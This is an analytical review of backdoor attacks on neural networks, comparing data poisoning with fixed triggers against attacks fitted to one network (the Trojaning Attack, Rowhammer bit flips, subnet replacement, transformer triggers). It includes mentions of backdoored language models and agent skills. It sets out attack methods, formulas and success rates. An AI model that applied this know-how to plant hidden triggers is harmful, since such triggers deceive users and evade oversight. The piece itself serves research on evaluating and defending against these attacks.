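# Model-Agnostic Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and How They Differ from Architecture-Specific Trojans

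## Backdoors and what "model-agnostic" claims about them

A backdoor, or Trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Ordinary testing misses it because ordinary test inputs do not contain the trigger, and the model works normally without it. The first such attacks on deep neural networks appeared in 2017. Two years later IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced a programme to detect them. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), still lists the complete removal of a Trojan as an unsolved problem.

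Some backdoor attacks work on only one particular network, and the attacker has to rebuild them for the next. Inventors of other attacks claim they are "model-agnostic", meaning that they work on whatever network the victim uses. Such an attack would be serious because the attacker could target many victims at once without knowing their networks. But two papers from 2020 use the term so differently that each calls "model-specific" what the other calls "model-agnostic".

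### One road sign and two ways to misread it

Suppose a car uses a camera to read road signs. Software crops each sign out of the picture and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. A neural network turns those numbers into 43 scores, one for each kind of sign in a commonly used German benchmark. The kind with the highest score is the network's answer.

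The network's architecture and weights determine the scores. The architecture is the number, type and size of the layers of arithmetic between input and output, and which layer feeds into which. The network used for this benchmark in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) had six convolutional layers, which pick out small local patterns anywhere in the image, followed by two dense layers, which combine them. The weights are the numbers by which the layers multiply. A person usually picks the architecture, and training sets the weights. Starting from random values, a program repeatedly runs labelled photographs through the network, measures the error with a formula (the loss) and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen,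 Liu and colleagues, 2017) writes a model as $f_\theta$, where $f$ is the architecture and $\theta$ is the weights. Much of the confusion over "model-agnostic" is about which of the two changes from one victim to the next.

Now let an attacker slip some extra photographs into the training set: stop signs with a small yellow square on them, labelled "speed limit". As Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write it, training then looks for the weights that minimise two sums at once,

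$$\sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_j L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j), \tilde{y}_j),$$

where $L$ is the loss on one photograph, the first sum runs over the honest photographs $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$, and the second runs over the poisoned ones. Nothing in the procedure tells the two apart. The network can bring both sums down by learning the signs properly and learning, besides, that a yellow square means "speed limit". The square is easy to learn, and in the poisoned photographs it is the only thing that predicts the label, so the network comes to rely on it strongly. That is the explanation in Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, who also describe the best-known case: Gu, Liu and colleagues, in *BadNets*, got a classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a small yellow sticker was on it. The owner of such a network, testing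 it on ordinary photographs, sees nothing wrong.

A sticker can also fool a network that nobody has tampered with. Inputs altered to do this, often imperceptibly, are called adversarial examples. An attacker who makes them exploits a weakness the network already has, and usually computes a new alteration for each image after training. A backdoor attacker instead creates the weakness and fixes the trigger in advance, and can then use that trigger on any image.

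The line between backdoors and adversarial perturbations is not sharp. Some adversarial patterns, called universal perturbations, also work on any image. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) therefore calls earlier backdoors a weaker version of them, since the backdoor attacker has to change the model as well as the input. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, states that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. That is a good rule of thumb but too strong, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also built "semantic" backdoors, whose trigger (for instance, a certain name in a film review) appears in inputs the attacker never touches.

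### What the attacker gains, spends and knows

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Guo and colleagues exclude inputs that already belong to the target class, because a speed limit sign with a sticker on it that is classified as "speed limit" is not evidence of a backdoor. Papers define ASR differently, so the definitions should be checked before two rates are compared. Some papers test triggered images from a single source class, which is a narrower task than redirecting images from every class. Others study untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer counts as a success, and report how far accuracy falls when the trigger is present.

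Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants it to stay unchanged, and it mostly does. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) prove for a simplified learner that the change in clean accuracy scales with the square of the fraction of training data that is poisoned, so when that fraction is small, the model's owner has almost nothing to notice.

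The poison rate, the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, varies widely between papers. When Tang and colleagues re-ran the BadNets attack for comparison, they used poisoned data equal to 20% of the original training set. Chen and colleagues added about 50 images to a face-recognition set of some 600,000, under 0.01%, and reached an ASR above 90%. An overall rate can also make an attack look harder to detect than it is. If all the poison is in one of ten equal classes, 1% of the whole set is 10% of that class, and someone who inspects the set class by class is much more likely to find it. Guo and colleagues therefore define a separate ratio for each class.

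In clean-label poisoning, every altered example keeps its correct label, so the attacker cannot label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. This restriction is realistic when someone else does the labelling. NIST gives the example of malware collections, where anyone may submit a file but antivirus software assigns the label.

Attackers also have reason to keep the trigger weak, because a conspicuous one is easier to spot. Seddik and Seddik derive the exact trade-off between the trigger's strength and the fraction of data poisoned. Their data form two Gaussian clouds, one per class. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one class, shifts those points a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction (the shift is the trigger) and flips their labels. For a linear classifier, which works with fixed features, the $\alpha$ needed to reach a given ASR grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$, so with a hundredth of the poison,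 the trigger has to be ten times as strong. For a neuron that adapts a feature to the data, as modern networks do, it grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, so the same reduction in poison requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. They found the same ordering when they trained real networks on three image datasets with and without feature learning.

This matters for model-agnostic claims because an attacker who releases a poisoned dataset can no longer change $\pi$ or $\alpha$. The same dataset can then be more than strong enough to backdoor one learner and too weak for another, even though the attacker targeted neither. The result depends on how the victim trains as well as which architecture the victim picks.

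Finally, attackers differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the victim's architecture and weights, a grey-box attacker knows only the architecture, and a black-box attacker knows neither. Definitions vary. NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data and settings, and its grey-box category covers several kinds of partial knowledge. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) uses "gray-box" for the case where attacker and victim train the same architecture from different random starting weights. An attacker's knowledge is also separate from their ability to tamper. The attacker in Chen and colleagues' paper knows nothing about the victim's model or its training data, but can plant a backdoor by adding a few pictures to the training set.

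### What a claim has to contain

Readers can check a model-agnostic claim only if the paper reports what the attacker reuses unchanged from one victim model to the next, the victim architectures, the attacker's knowledge and budget, and the attack success rate (ASR) on each victim separately.

Summaries tend to omit the last item. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), a paper about a defence, reports it properly. With the same attack settings on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, BadNets had success rates of 99.94% on the architecture VGG11, 99.62% on MobileNetV2 and 100% on DenseNet121. Because the paper lists each architecture, readers can see that all three are convolutional networks and that the results do not show whether the attack works on transformers. An average can also hide a failure on one architecture. Success rates of 98%, 95% and 20% average 71%, so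 a reader who saw only the average might think the attack works fairly well on all three architectures, when it usually fails on one.

Where the attacker has used a model to craft the poison, one more number helps:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{ASR on an architecture not used in crafting}}{\text{ASR when the poison was crafted on the victim's own architecture}}$$

In a hypothetical case, an attacker crafts poison on architecture P, and a victim trains architecture Q on it, giving an ASR of 45%. If poison crafted on Q itself would have given an ASR of 75%, retention is 45/75, or 0.60. Dividing instead by the ASR on P, say 90%, would give 0.50, but this figure conflates how well the poison transfers with how hard Q is to poison.

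Retention should also be reported with the raw ASR, because an attack with an ASR of 6% out of a possible 8% has a retention of 0.75 but is useless. A rate that low may not be caused by the attack. In Seddik and Seddik's model, an unpoisoned classifier sends triggered inputs to the target class as often as it makes ordinary mistakes, provided the trigger is unrelated to what separates the classes. Retention is of no use for poison with a fixed trigger, like the yellow square, because the attacker did not craft it on any architecture, so it has no source architecture to transfer from.

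Much of the trouble with published "model-agnostic" claims comes from confusing a reusable item with a repeatable procedure. A reusable item, such as poisoned data, code or a component, works on several victims unchanged, while a repeatable procedure works on each victim only after the attacker has fitted it to that victim. Repeatability is worth knowing about, but it is a much weaker claim, and nearly every well-described attack can make it. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on five networks, for tasks as different as recognising faces and steering a car, with a new trigger generated from each network. This shows that the procedure was repeatable, not that any trigger was reusable.

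Tables of results can look identical in the two cases. Souri and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, at a poison rate of 1%, an ASR of 85.27% on ResNet-18, 72.92% on MobileNetV2 and 75.15% on VGG11. It reads like the BadNets row above with lower numbers. But these are grey-box figures, and in each column the attacker had crafted the poison on the very architecture that the victim went on to train. Three architectures, three batches of poison. (They are just what one needs for the bottom half of the retention formula. The top half takes a separate experiment, and Souri and colleagues did run black-box tests as well.)

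Claims that a backdoor "transfers" deserve the same suspicion. *BadSkill* (2026) describes a backdoor in a small model bundled with a "skill", an add-on for AI agents. It reports an average ASR of 97.5% to 99.5% across eight language models and concludes that the attack transfers across architectures. But each of the eight appears to have undergone the poisoned training, since the paper compares clean and backdoored versions of every model. If so, the result shows that the poisoning can be repeated very reliably on eight models, but not whether a backdoor made for one of them would work in another.

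### Agnostic about what?

Several similar terms describe other changes that a backdoor can survive. A weight-agnostic backdoor survives retraining the same architecture from scratch. A dataset-agnostic one survives a change of training data, and a task-agnostic one survives adaptation of the model to a new task.

None of these properties implies that the attack works on a different architecture. The clearest proof is an attack that has two of them but doesn't work across architectures. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) hid a backdoor in the layout of a VGG-11 network and called it "weights- and dataset-agnostic". After they wiped the weights and retrained the network from scratch on a new dataset of faces, the trigger still reduced its accuracy to chance. This process removed backdoors that they had put into the weights of the same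 architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites another case in which the ASR was 96.2% after a full reset and clean retraining, compared with under 2% for BadNets. But the backdoor is part of one altered architecture, so a victim who picks a different architecture avoids it.

Poisoned data, by contrast, can backdoor a model whatever architecture and starting weights the victim chooses, and only changing the dataset removes the backdoor. But the backdoor is not task-agnostic. Goldblum and colleagues report that a basic backdoor can still do harm when the next user retrains only the last layer for a new task, but almost disappears when that user fine-tunes the whole network.

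Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use "data- and model-independent" to mean that the rule for stamping the trigger on an input does not depend on particular training data or weights. Their attacker tampers with the code that computes the loss during training. The attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and which architectures might be used, but not the actual data, the training settings or the finished model. The independence is limited, since the attacker has some list of possible architectures in mind.

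### Is poisoned data model-agnostic?

Tang and colleagues set out four principles for a good Trojan attack. The first is that the attack should be model-agnostic, by which they mean that an attacker can apply it to different networks "with minimum efforts". They say earlier data poisoning is "specific to the model" and cannot meet this principle.

Their reason is that the older methods require retraining. In their scenario, an attacker fine-tunes a trained network on a poisoned dataset and has to repeat the whole process for the next network. In their comparison, each injection by an older method took about a tenth of the original training time, which meant several hours to several days. They left the older methods out of the ImageNet comparison because retraining on its 1.3 million photographs would have taken too long. Their own TrojanNet, a tiny module that the attacker attaches to a trained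 network, took only seconds to inject.

Goldblum and colleagues use "model-agnostic" to mean nearly the reverse. In their survey, an attack is model-agnostic if it works on different models trained on the same poisoned dataset, and the standard case is the plain attack with a sticker and a wrong label. They discuss TrojanNet in their chapter on model-specific attacks and note that it falls outside the standard threat model because it modifies the architecture. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023), a survey of attacks on language systems, similarly defines model-agnostic attacks as those an attacker can use on multiple systems trained on a poisoned dataset.

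One reply to Tang and colleagues is that training isn't part of the attacker's work if someone else was going to train the network anyway. If an attacker releases one poisoned dataset and fifty companies train fifty architectures on it, the companies pay for all fifty training runs. Chen and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that such an attack needs no access to the training process. Some of the disagreement probably arose because Gu and colleagues set BadNets in outsourced training, where the attacker also trains the network. In that setting, Tang and colleagues are right to count training as the attacker's work.

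Tang and colleagues count the computation an attacker needs for each victim once the victim's network exists, while Goldblum and colleagues count what the attacker must know about the network before it exists. Neither measure includes access, which may well be the biggest obstacle in practice. To use TrojanNet, the attacker has to get hold of each finished model, fit the module's outputs to that model's labels, and get the altered version back into use. An attacker who poisons data has to get it into a training set only once, but the intended victims must train on that set, so a poisoned road-sign dataset would not affect a face recogniser.

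Whether data poisoning is specific to the model depends on who does the training. It is specific when the attacker starts with a finished network and retrains it. When victims train their own models, poisoned data with a fixed trigger is about as independent of the model as an attack can be, subject to the earlier point about budget. TrojanNet is also model-agnostic, in that it works across finished networks that the attacker can access. The term "model-agnostic" is therefore clear only alongside a description of who trains the model and when the attacker gains access.

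Clean-label attacks also poison data, but they often use a model to compute their alterations, so Goldblum and colleagues list them as model-specific. If the attacker doesn't know the victim's model, they train a stand-in, called a surrogate, and hope the poison also works on the victim's model. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) addresses the hard version of this problem, in which the surrogate and the victim's model may differ in both architecture and training data. The attacker can reuse the poison in that setting, but how well it works on another architecture has to be tested experimentally.

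Surveys classify backdoors differently. Reese and colleagues separate triggers that enter through training data from manipulated weights and altered architectures. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, use five groups: data, models, software libraries, neurons and hardware. Guo and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker controls all of the training or only part of it, and *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) similarly divides attackers who supply a finished model from those who poison somebody else's data. Judging a model-agnostic claim requires knowing both how much of the training the attacker controls and what the attacker can reuse. Sorted by what can be reused, the published attacks fall into five kinds.

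| Kind of attack | Reused item | What the attacker must know | Who trains the victim model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to one network | None; the attacker repeats the procedure for each network | Architecture and weights (white-box) | Its maker first; the attacker then retrains part of it |
| Fixed-trigger data | The poisoned examples | The task and its labels; nothing about the model (black-box) | The victim, or the attacker where training is outsourced |
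| Data made with another model | The poisoned examples | Enough about the task and data to train a stand-in; the architecture too in the grey-box case | The victim; the attacker trains only the stand-in |
| Training code | The altered loss computation | The task, the general kind of data and the possible architectures | The victim, running the attacker's code |
| Added component or structure | A trigger-detecting module, or an altered layer | For a module, the finished model's inputs and output labels; for a structure, the architecture it alters, but not the weights | For a module, its maker, with no retraining; for a structure, the attacker or the victim, even from scratch |

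## Attacks built for one particular network

An attacker can put a backdoor in one particular network by taking a trained copy, computing from its weights where it is easiest to influence, and altering it there. Liu and colleagues developed this method in their Trojaning Attack. In their scenario, a company publishes a network for self-driving cars. Someone downloads it, changes it so that a special roadside sign makes the car do a U-turn, and republishes it. The two versions have the same layers and differ only in their weights, millions of numbers that nobody can interpret by inspection.

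The main advantage of attacking a finished network is that the attacker needs neither its training data nor any part in its training. But the lack of data also makes the attack harder. Liu and colleagues first tried incremental learning, which trains a finished network on new examples without the old ones. They trained a face recogniser further on stamped pictures of strangers. The stamp then worked on 99% of stamped pictures of strangers but only 36% of stamped pictures of people the network already knew. Incremental learning makes only small changes, to preserve what the network has learned, and these could not outweigh the network's existing response to a familiar face.

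### The Trojaning Attack in three stages

The attacker starts with the trigger. They choose its shape and position (in the running example, the outline of the Apple logo) and then a neuron in one of the middle layers. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its value depends on a weighted sum of values from the layer before. The attacker wants a neuron that a few pixels can easily push around, so they take the one with the largest total of absolute incoming weights,

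$$n = \arg\max_t \sum_j |W_{j,t}|,$$

where $W_{j,t}$ is the weight from unit $j$ of the preceding layer to unit $t$. They then look for pixel values inside the shape that bring the neuron's value $f_n(x)$ as close as possible to a high target $v$:

$$\min_x \; (v - f_n(x))^2, \qquad x = 0 \text{ outside the shape}.$$

The attacker uses gradient descent, as in training, but adjusts the pixels instead of the weights. In the paper's example, the plain logo gives the neuron a value of 0.1. The attacker sets a target of 100, and the search turns the logo into a patch of coloured noise that gives a value of 10, which Liu and colleagues considered large enough.

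The choice of neuron, the function $f_n$ and the direction of every step all depend on the weights of this one network. The choice of neuron matters a great deal even within a single layer. In the face recogniser, the search raised the value of the neuron picked by the rule from 0 to 107.06, but left a randomly picked one at 0. The backdoor built on the rule's neuron worked on 91.6% of stamped faces from the original dataset, compared with 47.4% for the one built on the random neuron.

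Next the attacker makes substitutes for the missing training data. For each person the network can name, they start from an average of many faces in an unrelated public dataset, which the network assigns to that person with a confidence of about 0.1. They adjust the pixels until the confidence is close to 1. The result usually looks nothing like the person. It is a picture of what this network's weights respond to, and that is enough for retraining this network. It is also by far the slowest stage. For the face recogniser, with its 2,622 possible answers, it took 5,000 minutes on a laptop, compared with 13 for the trigger. (The paper's text says that the attack can deal with a very complex network within a day. Its own timings add up to more than three and a half, and Liu and colleagues wrote "several days" on their conference slides.)

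Finally, the attacker retrains only the layers between the chosen neuron and the output. The training data includes each substitute picture twice, once unaltered with its own label and once stamped with the trigger and given the attacker's target label. In the paper's illustration, the weight from the chosen neuron to the target label rises from 0.5 to 1, while other weights leading to the target shrink to compensate. Without that compensation, the network would start classifying ordinary faces as the target too.

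### How well it worked

Liu and colleagues attacked five networks. Four were classifiers that identified faces, spoken numbers, ages and the attitude of a sentence. The fifth steered a car in a simulator, and the trigger was a roadside billboard. When the billboard was in view, the steering error rose from 0.018 to 0.393, and the car drifted right until it left the track.

Across the classifiers, the attack added 2.35% to the test error on average. The trigger worked on 96.58% of stamped inputs from the original datasets and 97.15% of stamped inputs from elsewhere. It worked least often on the sentence network, at 90.8% and 88.6%. These rates count every stamped input, including any that already belonged to the target class. This hardly affects the rates for the face network, which has 2,622 possible identities, but it inflates those for the sentence network, because the target was "positive"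 and some of the test sentences were already positive.

Two comparisons test whether this fitting improves the attack. In the first, the attacker optimises the trigger to excite the target's output node directly instead of the inner neuron. Clean accuracy was the same, 78.0%, but the attack succeeded on 18.7% of stamped faces from the original dataset, compared with 100% for the inner neuron. A small patch of pixels has little influence on the output of an unaltered network, and there are no layers after the output for the attacker to retrain.

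In the other comparison, the attacker starts with a ready-made trigger, such as a company logo, finds the neurons that react to it and strengthens their links to the labels. The resulting network classified 65% of clean faces correctly, and the attack succeeded on 64% of faces stamped with the trigger. Liu and colleagues explain that an arbitrary logo affects many neurons, but each only slightly. The attacker must therefore enlarge many weights to produce a confident answer, which harms the network's normal behaviour.

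Backdoors do not need fitted triggers. The yellow square in BadNets was arbitrary, and it worked because the network was trained on images containing it, which let every layer adapt to it. Fitting a trigger to a network only partly makes up for not adapting every layer in this way. In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) compared both attacks with an even more economical one of their own, the Targeted Bit Trojan (TBT). They ran all three on VGG-16, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of street-number photographs.

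| Attack | Weights changed | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy (91.42% before) | CIFAR-10 ASR | SVHN clean accuracy (99.56% before) | SVHN ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, plain square | 11 million | 87.91% | 99.80% | 98.95% | 99.98% |
| Trojaning Attack | 5,120 | 88.16% | 93.71% | 75.32% | 75.50% |
| TBT | 150 | 86.34% | 93.15% | 73.87% | 73.81% |

On SVHN, the fitted attacks removed about a quarter of the network's accuracy and still failed on a quarter of triggered images, while the plain square worked on nearly all triggered images. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Trojaning Attack, because Rakin and colleagues used their own version, with a batch of real test images in place of the reconstructed ones. Still, fitting a backdoor to a network did not make it stronger, although it required fewer changes and no training access.

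### Why the trigger does nothing special elsewhere

The stamp works because of two things that exist only in the altered network. The first is the match between the stamp's pixels and the chosen neuron. If the same architecture is trained again from different random starting weights, the unit in that position will compute something else, so there is no particular reason to expect a pattern tuned to raise the old unit's activation to 107 to affect the new one. A different architecture may have no corresponding unit at all.

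The attack also relies on the strengthened path from that neuron to the target label. Even if two networks had learned similar features and the stamp activated some neuron in the second, it wouldn't produce the attacker's answer, because nobody has retrained the second network to connect that neuron to the target.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues comes close to testing whether a trigger would work on an unrelated network. They adapted the age network to recognise gender by retraining its last two layers, starting once from the clean version and once from the backdoored one. The adapted clean version classified 76.7% of ordinary faces and 74.8% of stamped ones correctly, so the stamp lowered its accuracy by about two percentage points. The trigger had been fitted to this clean network, which lacked only the malicious retraining. An unrelated network would lack both that retraining and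 the fit to the trigger.

After the victim retrained part of the backdoored version, the stamp still disrupted it, but the attacker could no longer choose the outcome. Accuracy was 76.2% on ordinary faces and 56.0% on stamped ones, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The stamp still had an effect because the attacker had put the backdoor in an early layer, which the retraining did not change. The attacker lost control of the outcome because the target had been an age range, and the adapted network does not predict age ranges.

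Changing the architecture costs the attacker their design choices too. The best layer for the chosen neuron was usually somewhere in the middle. A neuron near the input responds to only a small part of the trigger, and one near the output leaves few layers to retrain, so where the middle lies has to be found again for each network. Even the outline mattered. On the face recogniser a compact logo worked on 95.5% of stamped faces and a watermark spread across the whole picture on 59.1%. Some of that network's layers pass on only the largest value in each small region, and the neurons responding to the thin strokes of a watermark less often supplied it. On their slides, Liu and colleagues call the trigger "input-agnostic" but "per model": it works on any input, but the attacker has to make a new one for each network. (Hidden-trigger and feature-collision poisoning also rely on a match with one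 network's internal features, though they deliver it through training data.)

### Fitted to the exact bits

The Trojaning Attack produces an altered file that somebody has to download, whereas TBT alters a clean network that is already in use. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) describes TBT as the first backdoor inserted at the inference stage. TBT relies on Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory can change bits in neighbouring rows from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The attacker needs to know the architecture, every weight and the number format used to store them, but needs no training data, only a batch of sample images (128 for CIFAR-10).

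The trigger closely resembles the earlier one. The attacker finds the last-layer inputs with the most influence on the target class and optimises a patch to drive them all to a value of 10. They then work out new values for the few weights that connect those inputs to the target class, and compare the old and new values bit by bit to find which bits to flip.

In their best-known result, Rakin and colleagues flipped 84 of 88 million bits and reached an ASR of 92%. Those flips also lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to about 82%, a drop an owner might well notice. With 413 flips, clean accuracy was 89.09% and ASR was 93.23%. The method also requires a network that ends in a dense layer. When they adapted it to an architecture without one, the attack still succeeded 99% of the time, but clean accuracy fell to 77%.

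A list of bits depends on the weights more tightly than a trigger does, because of the way a computer stores them. In the 8-bit format used here, a weight is

$$w = \Delta\left(-2^7 b_7 + \sum_{i=0}^{6} 2^i b_i\right),$$

where each $b_i$ is 0 or 1 and $\Delta$ is a step size. Flipping $b_6$ adds $64\Delta$ if the bit was 0 and subtracts $64\Delta$ if it was 1. So the same list, applied to a network with other weights, will push some of them the wrong way. The victim doesn't even have to switch networks for this to happen. As Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, point out, a list computed from the weights goes stale once the victim fine-tunes the model.

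Some recent attacks need even more knowledge than TBT. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also requires a map of the faults in the individual memory chip, because even chips sold as the same product by the same manufacturer differ in which bits will flip. A backdoor that works on one device may therefore fail on another that runs an identical network. The procedure worked on three chips, but the researchers built each backdoor from that chip's map, so the result doesn't show that one backdoor would work on several chips.

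Other attacks have roughly the same requirements as TBT. *TFL* (2026) makes a language model give false answers to chosen prompts, rather than using a stamp that works on any input. The attacker has the architecture and weights and can compute gradients from a small set of samples, but has no training data. *FlipVLA* (2026) applies bit-flip backdoors to models that control robots, again without retraining. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the attacker edits the stored model before anyone runs it, which requires read and write access to the whole weight file.

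Needing the victim's exact weights is a demanding requirement when the model is private to a company. In *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026), the victim runs a publicly released model, so the attacker downloads the weights. Relying on one set of weights limits an attack much less when thousands of people use the same set, but it becomes a real limitation when each of them fine-tunes the model.

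A few researchers have tried to design attacks that need less knowledge of the victim's network. The attacker in *Invisible Hands* (2025) searches a public language model with the same architecture as the victim's. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026), the attacker picks bit positions on a language model and tries them on image-and-text models built on top of it, without seeing those models' weight values. Even between such closely related models, flipping the bit at the same position can change the weight by a different amount, since each model has its own step size.

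Abumandour and colleagues go furthest, with an attack that needs only the architecture and keeps working while the victim fine-tunes the model. However, it reduces the model's accuracy to chance instead of planting a backdoor. This takes far less precision, because a backdoor must leave the network working normally for everyone who lacks the trigger.

### Knowing the architecture but not the weights

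An attacker can plant a backdoor without knowing the victim's weights by overwriting some of them. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) proposed this method, called subnet replacement, in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*. They objected that earlier attacks on deployed models need a new gradient analysis for every copy, which is awkward to run on a victim's machine and scales badly.

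Their attacker trains a very narrow network separately, often just one channel wide, to do nothing except detect the trigger. If $g$ is this subnet, $T(x)$ is the picture $x$ with the trigger added and $a$ is a large number such as 20, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\, g(x)^2 + \lambda\,(g(T(x)) - a)^2 \,\right],$$

so that the output is near 0 on ordinary pictures and near $a$ on triggered ones. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The attacker then writes the subnet's weights over one equally narrow strip of the victim's network, sets the connections between the strip and its surroundings to zero, and links its output to the target class. The architecture stays as it was, unlike in attacks that bolt on an extra component.

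The strip's original weights don't matter because the attack overwrites them. The victim's remaining weights don't affect the detector either, since the zeroed connections block their signals. They matter only at the output, where $a$ must be large enough to outweigh the ordinary scores.

Qi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training ten copies of each of four architectures from different random seeds and attacking every copy. For ImageNet, they used one public model per architecture and overwrote ten randomly chosen strips, one at a time. The table gives medians, with the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

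| Architecture | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 accuracy loss | ImageNet ASR | ImageNet accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100.00% | 0.24 | 99.92% | 1.28 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.66% | 0.64 | not tested | not tested |
| ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10) or ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 99.74% | 3.45 | 100.00% | 5.68 |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.65% | 9.37 | 99.91% | 13.56 |

One subnet worked on ten CIFAR-10 copies of the network, each with weights it had never been fitted to, which is good evidence that the subnet is reusable and the backdoor is weight-agnostic. The backdoor isn't architecture-agnostic, though the table could easily be read that way. A subnet has to match the victim's layers one for one, so each row of the table needs its own subnet.

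The accuracy columns show that the attack also depends on the network's width. One channel is a negligible part of a wide network like VGG-16 but a sizeable part of a slim one like MobileNetV2, where accuracy would fall by 9 to 14 points and the owner would probably become suspicious. White-box attackers can pick weights that have little effect on accuracy, but an attacker who doesn't know the weights has to pick a strip without knowing how much accuracy will fall.

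Unlike TBT, this attack still works if the victim fine-tunes the model beforehand. Switching to another architecture stops it, as does reloading a clean copy after the attack. The attacker also needs write access to every copy they want to infect.

### Attacks designed around transformers

The attacks described so far depend on a particular network because the attacker lacks something else. Other attackers choose an architecture for what it lets them do, and most of this work concerns vision transformers. These cut a picture into square patches, typically 196 of 16 by 16 pixels each, and use self-attention to weigh every patch against every other, whereas a convolutional network builds up its answer from small neighbourhoods of the picture.

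In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor still works when the trigger appears in a different position from the one used in training. (This is a different Liu from the one behind the Trojaning Attack.) They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3-pixel trigger in a fixed place, then moved the trigger across the image. The attack's success rate averaged about 10% over all positions, no better than guessing among ten classes. They then fine-tuned a vision transformer on ImageNet with a trigger filling the central patch, and tested the trigger in all 196 patches. Success averaged 99.30% when the trigger replaced the patch and 79.76% when they overlaid it faintly on the image.

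The two tests differ in dataset, trigger and network size, so on their own they are weak evidence about the effect of architecture. But a larger convolutional network, ResNet-18, did no better on ImageNet, with averages of 5.04% and 7.52%. Liu, Qiao and colleagues attribute the difference to self-attention, which relates distant patches directly.

PASTA turns this into an attack. The attacker is a malicious supplier who controls the architecture, the weights and the whole of training. During training they place the trigger in one of nine patches at random, and they adjust trigger and weights by turns. Leaving out the terms that keep the trigger inconspicuous, the problem is

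$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta, t^*), \qquad t^* = \arg\min_t L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta, t),$$

where $\theta$ is the weights and $t$ the trigger. Each is the best answer to the other. In the Trojaning Attack only the trigger was fitted to existing weights, whereas here the fit runs both ways, so there is even less reason to expect $t^*$ to mean anything to a different network.

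The finished trigger worked in any patch, with an attack success rate of 99.13% averaged over all positions and four datasets. Clean accuracy fell most on ImageNet, from 77.34% to 73.38%. Liu, Qiao and colleagues also report success rates of 99.40% to 99.98% on four other transformers and call the attack "broadly compatible" with them. They ran the attack afresh on each one, so these results again show that the procedure can be repeated successfully.

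The PASTA paper summarises several earlier attacks. BadViT optimises a patch to capture as much of the model's attention as possible. TrojViT combines a patch trigger with vulnerable bits in memory, much as TBT does for convolutional networks. DBIA makes its trigger from a substitute dataset, for attackers who lack the original, and AIBA hides a faint trigger in the part of the picture the model already attends to. Liu, Qiao and colleagues write that BadNets, BadViT and DBIA together averaged 45.42% when the trigger could appear in any patch. BadViT alone scored at least 99.8% on every dataset, slightly above PASTA, but its trigger was very visible.

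Tailoring PASTA to transformers gave it a fainter trigger that works in different positions and, on most of the datasets, higher clean accuracy than BadNets, but an attacker content to put a visible stamp in one fixed place could backdoor a transformer without that tailoring. In the same comparison, BadNets used a plain, unoptimised stamp the size of one patch and reached an ASR between 97.77% and 99.93% on the four datasets when the stamp stayed where it had been in training. When the stamp was moved, the average ASR was between 1% and 15%, so transformers do not automatically spread the effect of every trigger to other positions. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 96.80% to 89.00% under BadNets, compared with 96.00% under PASTA.

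## Poisoned data with a fixed trigger

An attacker can choose a fixed trigger without using any network's weights or layers, and the same poisoned data works on many architectures. But it doesn't work on all of them, and can backdoor one network almost perfectly while having no effect on a smaller version of it.

### Two attacks from 2017

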